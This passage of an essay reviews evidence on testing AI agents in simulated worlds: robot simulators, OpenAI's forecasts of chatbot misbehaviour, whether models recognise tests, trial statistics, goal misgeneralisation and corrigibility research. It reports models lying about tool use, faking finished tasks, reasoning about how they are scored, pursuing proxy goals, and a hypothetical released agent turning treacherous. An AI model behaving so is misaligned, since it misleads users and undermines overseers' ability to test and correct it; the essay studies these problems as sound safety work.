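The simulators of Wang and colleagues and the one built on Veo are learned simulators, in which a neural network generates the video that the robot would see after each action, without programmed physics. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also uses a learned simulator and reports one of the highest correlations among these studies. Eight policies started from opening images in RoboArena, a large benchmark on real robots, and acted in generated video for 30 seconds at a time. A vision-language model then scored progress in each video from 0 to 5. Over 4,186 simulated trials, *r* was 0.989 and ρ was 0.970.

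Much of this success depended on the scoring. Generated video sometimes contains mistakes, such as an object vanishing as the robot reaches for it, and a pass-or-fail score would count these against the policy. The researchers gave partial credit for what the robot had achieved before the mistake. With pass-or-fail scores, ρ fell to 0.922 and *r* to 0.901. When the judge also used the shaky picture from the robot's wrist camera to decide whether the robot had succeeded, ρ fell to 0.862.

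Jeon and colleagues also edited the opening images to show places such as a spacecraft and a mine tunnel, and still found an *r* of 0.970 when they compared the scores with the same real results from ordinary rooms. The ranking therefore didn't depend much on the background, but this comparison can't show whether the policies would work in a real mine.

### Copying one scene or varying many

Most of these studies reconstruct or closely imitate particular real scenes. In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) instead use EgoGym, a simulator that gives up visual realism for speed and variety. It places objects from a collection of 915 in varying arrangements, generates doors and drawers at random, changes surface textures and adds distracting objects. The researchers argue that small differences between a replica and the real scene can mislead developers who try to raise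 their score in the replica, whereas a policy cannot easily specialise in a world that keeps changing.

Cui and colleagues checked EgoGym by sending four versions of a policy for picking up objects to an evaluator who didn't know the simulated scores. The results of 250 real runs agreed closely with those of 5,000 simulated episodes. Simulated and real success rates were also close for two quite different policies. Cui and colleagues' own policy picked up the object in 79.9 per cent of attempts in EgoGym and 83.2 per cent on a real Stretch robot. For π0.5, a general-purpose policy from another developer, the figures were 20.9 per cent in EgoGym and 25.0 per cent on a real Franka arm.

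This is the best evidence so far in favour of crude test worlds for robots, although it covers only one simple skill and the researchers call their real data limited. The policy was also well suited to a crude world, because it had learned to pick things up from 14,606 demonstrations in 289 places and is given the position of the point to grasp as well as a picture. Zhang and colleagues' policies, which were trained in a single workspace, depended much more on matching colours.

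Besides ranking policies, EgoGym helped the researchers find a fault in one. One version of the policy often gripped an object but failed to lift it high enough. The researchers traced this to parts of the training recordings where the hand barely moved after gripping, and removing those parts produced a better version. A crude simulation can help developers find a fault like this even if it doesn't predict exactly how often the fault would occur in a real kitchen.

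### Forecasting a language model's conduct

The robot studies measure skill, but the 2023 post is about conduct. The most detailed comparison of simulated and real conduct is from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (June 2026), reports how well the company could forecast misbehaviour by a new version of ChatGPT. Fidelity in this work depends on whether the simulated conversations and tools resemble those the model will encounter after release, not on pictures.

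The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies the users. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use a language model with fixed instructions to count how often each known kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
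5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, help with violent crime, unsafe replies about self-harm and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern honesty. They include inventing the results of a tool, hiding uncertainty and saying that a task is finished when it isn't, which a bakery owner would want to know about too. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

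| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across the 20 categories and three forecast releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, the size of an error depends on the ratio between the two rates, so a forecast of 1 for a real rate of 2 is as wrong as a forecast of 100 for a real rate of 200.

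This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts, while using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would have given about 0.87.

It is harder to predict whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared forecasts from deployment simulation with those from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before. In 13 cases, the rate of misbehaviour in a category that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92 per cent), compared with 7 (54 per cent) for Challenging Prompts. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned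 extremism, where its unsafe rate was zero for every model and so gave no direction.

Ordinary conversations thus predicted ordinary use better than a collection of hard cases did. The hard prompts are real too, but they are very unrepresentative of what people write. This is a difference in task fidelity, and it would matter just as much in a simulated village. A test filled with insults, betrayals and temptations may show designers how an agent behaves under pressure, but not how often it would misbehave in a normal week.

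The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 did not beat the assumption that nothing would change from GPT-5.2, although the researchers had also predicted, before looking at the real data, that they would. The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising the real number of cases would be if the forecast rate were correct. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and the statistical test gave no support for an advantage (*p* = 0.66). Its poor forecast for fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled out its good one for lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

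The simulation was more useful when rates had changed a lot. Among categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulated forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of 11 cases. For smaller changes, it was closer in only 3 of 9. The researchers suggest that the method has a fixed bias, which matters most when the change is small. Developers can't make full use of this pattern because they don't know before release which rates will change.

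### Where the errors came from

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that their automatic search would have discovered it before release. But they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so they had forecast a decrease when the rate increased.

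To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment as well as on the older ones from GPT-5.2. This gave them three rates to compare:

- *F*, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 replying to GPT-5.2's conversations in simulation
- *S*, from GPT-5.4 replying to its own conversations in simulation
- *P*, the real rate for GPT-5.4

The total error is *F*/*P*, which equals (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*P*). *F* and *S* come from the same model and simulated environment, so *F*/*S* measures the error from using older conversations. *S* and *P* come from the same model and type of conversation, so *S*/*P* measures the error from the environment, including its tools. The two errors can partly cancel. If using older conversations doubles a rate and the simulated environment divides it by four, the forecast will be half the real rate.

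The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. The users' text was realistic enough for a fairly good forecast, but poor dynamic fidelity made some of the results inaccurate.

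The forecasts were less accurate when they were based on less realistic conversations. The researchers replaced recent private conversations with 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 between volunteers and much older models. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the forecasts still identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The outdated sample was therefore good enough for a rough estimate, and outside researchers could use it to compare models from different companies.

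### Making simulated tools harder to recognise

Tools are harder to simulate than conversation because their output depends on things outside the text. If a programming agent opens a file, the result depends on what the file contains at that moment. Developers can't safely connect an unreleased model to the real systems, since it might delete data or leak secrets during the test, which is the kind of harm they want to predict.

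Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's programming agent, and gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

- the original record, so that it could give the same reply to the same request and reproduce faults such as a lost connection
- a copy of the program code from the time of the conversation, in which it could run many of the commands
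- a searchable collection of earlier requests to tools and the replies
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything

To measure the improvement, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same record and asked which was real. When the simulation was produced without the extra help, the model chose it 11.6 per cent of the time. With all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5 per cent, almost exactly the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

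This doesn't prove that the simulated tools are good enough for forecasting. The judge and the model simulating the tools were both versions of GPT-5.4, and a more capable judge might notice differences that this one missed. But the researchers also compared behaviour directly, and GPT-5.4 misbehaved with the simulated tools at rates similar to those in the real records.

### Whether the model treated the simulation as a test

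An accurate simulation should also make a model no more suspicious than real use does. Williams and colleagues examined this with GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of the model whether a record came from a test, and searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. They also looked for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about how somebody will check or score the work. The table shows the percentage of records in which each occurred:

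| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

The simulation was very close to real use, while the specially written tests were almost always recognisable. The clues were mostly obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file named "solution.py". Better graphics would not hide such clues. A simulated village would still be recognisable as a test if every villager spoke in exam questions.

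Deployment simulation avoids most of these clues because real people wrote the messages, but its reliance on those messages is also its main limitation as a model for other test worlds. The forecasts require a large record of how people used a similar system, and the researchers warn that the forecasts may fail if a new model can do things its predecessors couldn't. For most conversations, the researchers also generate only one reply, so the user never reacts to it. Developers of the first AGI would have no earlier deployment to sample from. Under the 2023 post's proposal, the agent couldn't read such conversations anyway, because they contain so much information about our world.

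## How much do a million cheap trials prove?

Robots fail often enough that researchers can count the failures and check simulated scores against real ones. The third premise of the 2023 post instead relies on a perfect record, a million successes in a million varied situations, to predict good behaviour outside the test world. Even if developers achieved that record, its value would depend on how varied the trials were and whether they covered the situations the agent will meet in deployment.

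### What a perfect record rules out

Suppose that the agent misbehaves with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent, so a failure in one makes a failure in another no more or less likely. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for *p*, we look for the value that would make a perfect record unlikely, conventionally a 5 per cent chance:

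(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After a million trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit for the failure rate is about 3 in a million.

For one bakery whose agent makes 100 decisions a day, this would mean at most about one failure every nine years. But a popular AI system could easily make a billion decisions, and the same limit would allow about 3,000 failures. That might be acceptable if the failures are badly iced cakes, but not if one of them is a treacherous turn. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take 3 billion trials without a failure, which would cost $21 billion at the $7 per episode calculated earlier.

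The retries that a simbox allows weaken the evidence further. An agent that fails on average 3 times in a million situations has a 5 per cent chance of getting through a million without failing. If developers test 20 such agents, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. They can guard against this by testing the agent that passed on a million new situations.

### When the trials resemble each other

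To get a million trials, designers would probably write a thousand or so scenarios and run each one many times, changing details such as the customers' names or the position of the flour. An agent that behaves well in one run of a scenario will usually behave well in the next, so the second run provides less new information than the first.

Statisticians who design surveys have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They correct for it with a quantity called the design effect. If there are *k* scenarios with *m* runs each, and *w* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, then

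design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*w*

effective number of trials = *km* ÷ design effect.

The correlation *w* is 0 if runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if every run of a scenario has the same result. With 1,000 scenarios, 1,000 runs of each and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9. The million trials therefore carry about as much information as 10,000 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 3 in a million to about 3 in 10,000. Other ways of dividing up the trials give very different results:

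| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total trials | Effective trials (*w* = 0.1) | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 5,263 | 570 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 9,911 | 303 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 10,000 | 300 in a million |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1 million | 526,316 | 5.7 in a million |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 3 in a million |

Running each of the thousand scenarios ten times provides more than half the information that unlimited runs would. After that, the money is better spent on new scenarios. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots, similarly runs each task only ten times. For a task with a success rate near 50 per cent, this leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way. The average over all tasks is much more precise, because the effective sample grows with the number of tasks.

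The design effect gives only an approximate limit here, because its formula describes the precision of an average, and we are applying it to a record with no failures. We get the figure of 3 in 10,000 if the agent misbehaves in one run out of ten in a few bad scenarios and never in the rest, which gives a correlation of about 0.1. A thousand runs of each scenario will almost certainly expose any bad one in the test, so a perfect record means that at most about 3 in 1,000 scenarios are bad. The agent misbehaves in a tenth of the runs in those scenarios, so its overall failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. If failure rates instead vary smoothly between scenarios, the limit can be several times lower with the same correlation.

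Developers also can't measure *w* from a perfect record, because there are no failures to compare. They would have to assume a value, perhaps one based on earlier agents that failed. In the worst case, both the world and the agent are deterministic, so every repeat of a scenario is identical and a thousand runs of it provide no more evidence than one.

### Situations that the test world lacks

The upper limit applies only to the mix of situations from which designers drew the trials. Let *u* be the share of real situations that have no counterpart in the test world. The real failure rate is

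(1 − *u*) × (failure rate in covered situations) + *u* × (failure rate in uncovered situations).

The trials alone put no limit on the failure rate in real situations that have no counterpart in the simulation, so a guarantee has to allow for the agent always failing there. If 1 per cent of real situations are like this, a million independent trials without a failure give an upper limit on the overall failure rate of 0.99 × 0.000003 + 0.01, or 1.0003 per cent. A thousand trials would give 1.3 per cent, so the other 999,000 lower the limit by only 0.3 percentage points. Even a billion trials could not bring it below 1 per cent, which allows 10 million failures in a billion decisions.

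The agent may still behave well in the situations the trials didn't cover. The second premise of the 2023 post is a reason to expect that it will, because doing what people want may not depend on the details of the world. But the number of trials can't provide that reason. For example, the author predicts that after release, an agent that learned to obey in a simbox without computers will also obey an order not to improve its own programming. No number of trials in the simbox can test this directly, because nobody there can give such an order.

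Release itself creates another new situation because, as the author points out, the agent will discover that its makers deceived it about the nature of reality and shut down many of its predecessors. It might then want revenge. From then on, it makes every decision with knowledge it had in none of the million trials. If this knowledge affects its conduct, *u* is close to 100 per cent. The author's plan to have human players mistreat AIs in the simbox would cover part of this gap.

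Even when a test covers a situation, it can mislead if the situation comes up at the wrong frequency. Suppose a chance to cheat a customer without being caught arises in 100 of the million trials, but in one of every 100 real decisions. A perfect record in those 100 trials gives an upper limit of about 3 per cent on how often the AI cheats when it has the chance. Multiplying that by the real frequency of such chances gives a limit of about 3 failures in 10,000 decisions, which is a hundred times the limit for the test as a whole. Developers can reduce this problem by running more of the trials that matter most, but only for situations they have thought of.

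### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Real trials can reveal errors in the simulation that further simulated trials would only repeat. Statisticians have a method called prediction-powered inference for combining a large number of cheap, unreliable results with a small number of expensive, reliable ones. In a bakery, it could work as follows (the numbers are invented):

1. Run the agent in many thousands of simulated situations. It fills the order correctly in 90 per cent of them.
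2. Choose 50 situations at random and reproduce them in a real bakery. The agent succeeds in 35 of the real versions (70 per cent) and 44 of the simulated ones (88 per cent).
3. Calculate the average difference between the real and simulated results, which is −18 percentage points.
4. Add this to the simulated average. The estimate is 90 − 18 = 72 per cent.

The estimate is 2 points higher than one based on the real trials alone, because the 50 chosen situations were slightly harder than average in simulation and so were probably slightly harder in reality too. The method is right on average even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the third step corrects for any general tendency to overestimate or underestimate. But a poor simulator makes individual estimates less precise.

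The variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would scatter if developers repeated the whole procedure, is

σ_S²/*N* + (σ_R² + σ_S² − 2*c*σ_Rσ_S)/*n*.

Here *N* is the number of additional simulated trials and *n* the number of matched pairs. σ_R² and σ_S² are the variances of individual real and simulated results, and *c* is the correlation between the two results in a pair. Adding simulated trials shrinks only the first term, so once *N* is large, the precision depends on the number of pairs and how strongly the paired results correlate.

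With 50 pairs, a very large *N* and variances of 0.25 (the value when successes and failures are equally common), the estimate from real trials alone has a variance of 0.25/50 = 0.005. If the correlation is 0.9, the combined estimate has a variance of (0.25 + 0.25 − 0.45)/50 = 0.001, the same as 250 real trials would give. If the correlation is 0.4, the variance is (0.25 + 0.25 − 0.20)/50 = 0.006, which is worse than using the real trials alone, because the simulated results add more noise than they remove. When the two variances are equal, the method helps only if the correlation is above 0.5.

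Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the simulated results a weight λ:

estimate = real average + λ × (simulated average over all extra trials − simulated average over the pairs).

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. With a very large *N*, the best weight is the covariance of the paired results divided by the variance of the simulated ones. As *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) explains for estimates of this general kind, the variance is then (1 − *c*²) times that of the real trials alone. In the example, this gives:

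| Method | Standard error | Equivalent number of real trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real trials alone | 7.1 points | 50 |
| Correlation 0.9, full weight | 3.2 points | 250 |
| Correlation 0.9, best weight | 3.1 points | 263 |
| Correlation 0.4, full weight | 7.7 points | 42 |
| Correlation 0.4, best weight | 6.5 points | 60 |

With a correlation of 0.4, even an unlimited number of simulated trials is worth only about ten extra real ones.

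The best weight also has to be estimated from the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that tuning it never makes the estimate less precise when the number of pairs is very large. With few pairs it can, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Lunch*, because errors in estimating the weight add noise. For results that follow a bell curve, tuning with *n* pairs helps only if the correlation is above 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.14 for 50 pairs and 0.35 for ten. Mani and colleagues also warn against using the same pairs to choose the weight and to judge the uncertainty. In a test on protein data with 20 reliable measurements, this made the intervals too narrow, and they contained the true value only 87 per cent of the time.

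The correlation between pairs differs from the correlations in the previous section, which compared the average scores of several policies. A simulator can rank policies almost perfectly without predicting which particular order an agent will get wrong.

### The SureSim experiments

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method that applies prediction-powered inference to robot arms. The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the additional simulated trials, they used up to about 2,100 other 3D models.

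They tested two policies. One had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate and now had to do the same with other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose policy that they had trained further to put seven kinds of object into a box. They gave partial credit, such as half a point if the robot gripped the object but didn't move it to the right place.

Chance made it difficult to match real and simulated attempts, because small differences in an object's position can decide whether a grasp succeeds. The researchers therefore simulated each real starting position 20 times with the object shifted slightly, and averaged the results. They then repeatedly drew 60 pairs from their data and calculated a 90 per cent confidence interval for the policy's real score:

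| Test | Correlation between pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of real-minus-simulated differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | About 0.7 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

These savings are useful but modest. For the tomato policy, the ratio of the two variances suggests a saving of nearly half. SureSim probably saves less because it guarantees its intervals for any number of trials, which makes them wider. Badithela and colleagues also tried a less cautious method on artificial data, where they knew the true average. It sometimes gave narrower intervals, but these missed the true average too often.

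In the third test, the researchers left out the hardest starting position. π0 then scored an average of 0.98 out of 1 on the real robot, which left almost no variation for the simulator to predict. The differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores. An agent that nearly always behaves well would create the same problem in an alignment test.

In the second test, SureSim's intervals almost stopped shrinking after about 500 additional simulated trials. When the researchers reused their objects to simulate up to 50,000 trials, the intervals approached a minimum width set by the 60 pairs. Developers with 60 real trials would therefore gain little by increasing their simulated trials from 10,000 to a million.

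The method also assumes that the matched pairs and the additional simulated trials come from the same mix of situations. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because their additional objects came from a different collection. In the second test, the paired objects averaged 0.820 in simulation, but the additional ones averaged 0.772. Adding the correction gives an estimate of about 0.78, although the real objects averaged 0.825. If the additional objects aren't representative of those in deployment, the method adds an error of almost 0.05. Real situations without a simulated counterpart cause a similar problem, because they can't be paired.

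Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, report a much larger benefit from the same approach. They tested how well π0.5 could grasp a letter-shaped object, using three sets of 20 paired real and simulated trials. The real trials alone gave success rates of 75, 55 and 75 per cent. Adding 1,000 simulated trials changed the estimates to 70, 66 and 71 per cent, close to the 65 per cent measured in 300 other real trials. But real and simulated results disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs, and their correlation was only about 0.3. At that correlation, the variance formula predicts that the combined estimates should vary more than those from real trials alone, so with just three sets the improvement may be due to chance.

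### Why this doesn't work for rare failures

All these experiments estimate an average score, where successes and failures are both fairly common. Dangerous misbehaviour should be rare, so a few real trials reveal much less about it. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly in a million simulated trials and in 50 real trials that match some of them. By the rule of three, it could still misbehave in up to about 6 per cent of the real situations where it behaves well in simulation. The simulated trials can't lower this limit, because they don't show how often the simulation is wrong.

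Without further assumptions about how the simulated world relates to the real one, developers need about a million real trials to show that the real-world failure rate is at most 3 in a million. The simbox was supposed to make those trials unnecessary, and if a single failure could be catastrophic, nobody could safely run them.

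## Does good conduct carry over from a simple world?

In situations that the test world lacks, developers have to rely on the second premise of the 2023 post, that doing what others want doesn't depend on how the world looks or on its physics. The robotics experiments don't show whether this is true, because a robot that fails in an unfamiliar room has usually lost some of its skill. An agent that keeps its skill but uses it for the wrong purpose is more dangerous. Researchers have produced such agents in very simple games, and others have measured how much a language model's choices change when only the description of a situation changes.

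### Releasing the agent or repeating its training

The 2023 post proposes releasing the agent that passes, while Cannell would keep the design and train a new agent outside the simulation. A test can therefore evaluate either one finished agent or a training procedure, the program that turns data and experience into an agent.

If developers release the agent, its good conduct has to carry over to the real world. Doing what others want in a simulated village means serving the villagers, but after release it means serving people who look different, live differently and want things that no villager ever mentioned. An agent that had learned to serve only the villagers would do just as well in the test as one that had learned to serve people in general.

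If developers repeat the training on real-world material instead of releasing the village agents, the procedure has to produce the same kind of agent from the new material, and it might not. Suppose it rewards agents when human judges approve of their answers. In a village with few facts, the judges can check everything, so honesty is the best way to win approval. In the real world, they can't check a long argument about a new drug, so the procedure may reward whatever sounds convincing. It would then produce dishonest agents from real-world material, even though it had produced honest ones in every village.

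Under both plans, the test is more informative if developers have a theory of why the agent should behave well. They can use it to work out which differences between the worlds could matter, and try those first. Without a theory, they know only that the method worked in the worlds they tried.

In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes testing the training procedure directly. Designers would create many simulated worlds, each with its own artificial training data, its own inhabitants and a short program that determines whether the outcome counts as a failure, and run the complete training procedure in each one. By the rule of three, 300 independent worlds without a failure would put the procedure's failure rate below about 1 per cent. But each trial would be a full training run, which costs far more than the $7 episodes in the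 earlier example.

The designers also have to choose the distribution of worlds so that the real one is a plausible sample from it. Kalai still prefers a broad spread of worlds to one careful replica, because a replica that is wrong in an important way provides no guarantee.

### Agents that pursued the wrong goal

In 2017, DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* used crude worlds to study conduct. It presented a set of small boards, each with a different safety problem. The agent received a reward, but the designers also kept a hidden score for the behavior they wanted. On one board, the agent could take a shortcut it was supposed to avoid, but it lost points for doing so only if a supervisor was present. Two standard learning methods failed to solve the set satisfactorily. The boards showed that an agent can earn reward while behaving badly, even in a world of a few dozen squares. They couldn't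 show how an agent would treat a real supervisor, because the supervisor was only a mark on the board.

In these gridworlds, the visible reward often left out part of what the designers wanted. An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only reward. The researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

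The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The intended reward is for touching the coin, and a proxy reward would be for reaching the right-hand end. The training levels varied a great deal in layout and scenery, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the two rewards were identical for everything the agent did. Training for longer on those levels, or on a million more like them, can't separate the two rewards.

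Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, but a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lay in its path. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. An alignment test needs a similar baseline, since an agent that ignores the villagers' wishes will still fulfil some of them by accident.

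Langosco and colleagues found that a single trained system can contain two different proxies. Their learning method has an "actor", which chooses the actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was next to the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made this wall passable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. A developer who had inspected only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop there.

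In another of their games, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Similarly, an agent that learned to run a bakery where flour was always scarce might keep hoarding flour when the shelves were full.

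The researchers exposed these failures just by moving a coin or changing the number of keys, without changing the graphics or physics. A cartoon world was therefore enough to reveal a wrong goal, and more realistic scenery would not have prevented it. This supports using simple worlds, but the researchers found the failures because they knew which feature to change.

Another of their experiments counts against the second premise, because the agent's goal depended on how an object looked. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding trials where it had to cross the red line first. Its training had not determined whether the goal was "yellow" or "line". If the owner of a simulated bakery always wears a red apron, an agent could likewise learn to obey whoever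 wears one.

These agents were small networks trained from scratch, with no prior information about what a person might want. A language model is pre-trained on text about owners and aprons, so it is less likely to make this mistake, but pre-training doesn't rule out subtler ones.

### How much variety separates two goals

A little variety can be enough if it is of the right kind, though the amount needed seems to depend on the task. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. But when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within one corner of a maze, the agent kept relying on location until that region was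 quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, and that a share α of the training levels are "distinguishing", which means that pursuing the proxy there can lead to a lower score than pursuing the intended goal. The argument has three steps:

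1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average score is at most α below the best possible.
2. Training never finds the exact best policy. It stops at some policy whose average is within a small distance ε of the best.
3. If α is no larger than ε, the policy with the wrong goal is close enough to the best for training to stop there.

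For example, if one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, the wrong goal lowers the average score by at most 0.001. Developers would hardly notice this drop, yet the agent could fail every distinguishing level after release.

The researchers tested the theory in three gridworlds where a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. In two of the games, with ordinary random levels, the agent reliably learned the intended goal only when about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, the figure was about 1 per cent.

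The researchers then let an automatic adversary choose levels with high regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary supplies more of those levels until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, every version of this method worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing ones. The most powerful version, which could modify levels and was given the exact best score for each, did well in all three games at every share above zero that they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

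In practice, nobody knows the exact best score in a complicated world. When the adversary had to estimate it from the agent's past results, the method that modified levels did worse than random levels in the game with keys and chests. The approach suits plain worlds, where a program can quickly create and score new levels. But it assumes that the world can contain distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. In a simbox without computers, the adversary could never find a level that involves programming.

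### Learning what people want in Minecraft-like worlds

Cheese has a fixed value, whereas people's wishes are often vague and unstated. Minecraft is useful for studying these wishes because the game doesn't define what counts as playing well. Players have described language-model agents that were competent at the game but misunderstood requests. When asked for wood, they chopped down the player's tree house, and when asked for protection, they walled the player in.

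Even these anecdotes are hard to interpret. Many Minecraft agents have a ready-made command for mining wood that works without the agent looking at where the wood is, so the agent may not have known that the wood was part of a tree house. A test of whether an agent respects people's property has to ensure that the agent can see the property.

BASALT, a research competition that began in 2021, set Minecraft tasks that are easy to describe but hard to score automatically, such as making a waterfall or building a house that fits in with a village. The tasks had no reward function, so teams trained their agents with human demonstrations or feedback, and human judges compared the results. The competition tested whether people could convey a vague wish to a machine, but not whether an agent would respect that wish when it had a reason not to, because nothing in the tasks set the agent's interests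 against the judges'.

AssistanceZero, a 2025 project, addressed a harder version of the problem, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a Minecraft-like world without being told what the house should look like. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the assistant has to infer the plan from what the person does. It predicts the person's next actions and likely goal, then plans its own actions taking into account its uncertainty about both. In a study with human players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

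This is good evidence that an agent can learn to work out someone's intentions in a blocky world. But during training, the assistant and the builder share a reward, so the assistant gains nothing by building something else. A treacherous agent could be just as good at inferring people's plans, and that skill would help it deceive them. To study obedience, researchers would have to add a conflict, such as an order to stop when the agent would lose its reward by stopping.

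EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, designed *Alignment MineTest* to study conflicts of this kind. The project uses Minetest, an open-source game similar to Minecraft, and focuses on corrigibility, which includes letting operators update an agent or shut it down. The group hoped to show that standard reinforcement learning produces agents that are not corrigible, and then to develop methods to prevent this. When the group described the project, it was still adapting the game for training and had no results to report.

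### How a description changes a choice

With language models, researchers can change the story around a decision without changing the decision itself. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,535 stories about serious risks, each based on one of six simple two-player games. In one story, a defence minister has to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them faster, while a rival makes the same decision. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side does better by deploying faster, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if both had accepted limits.

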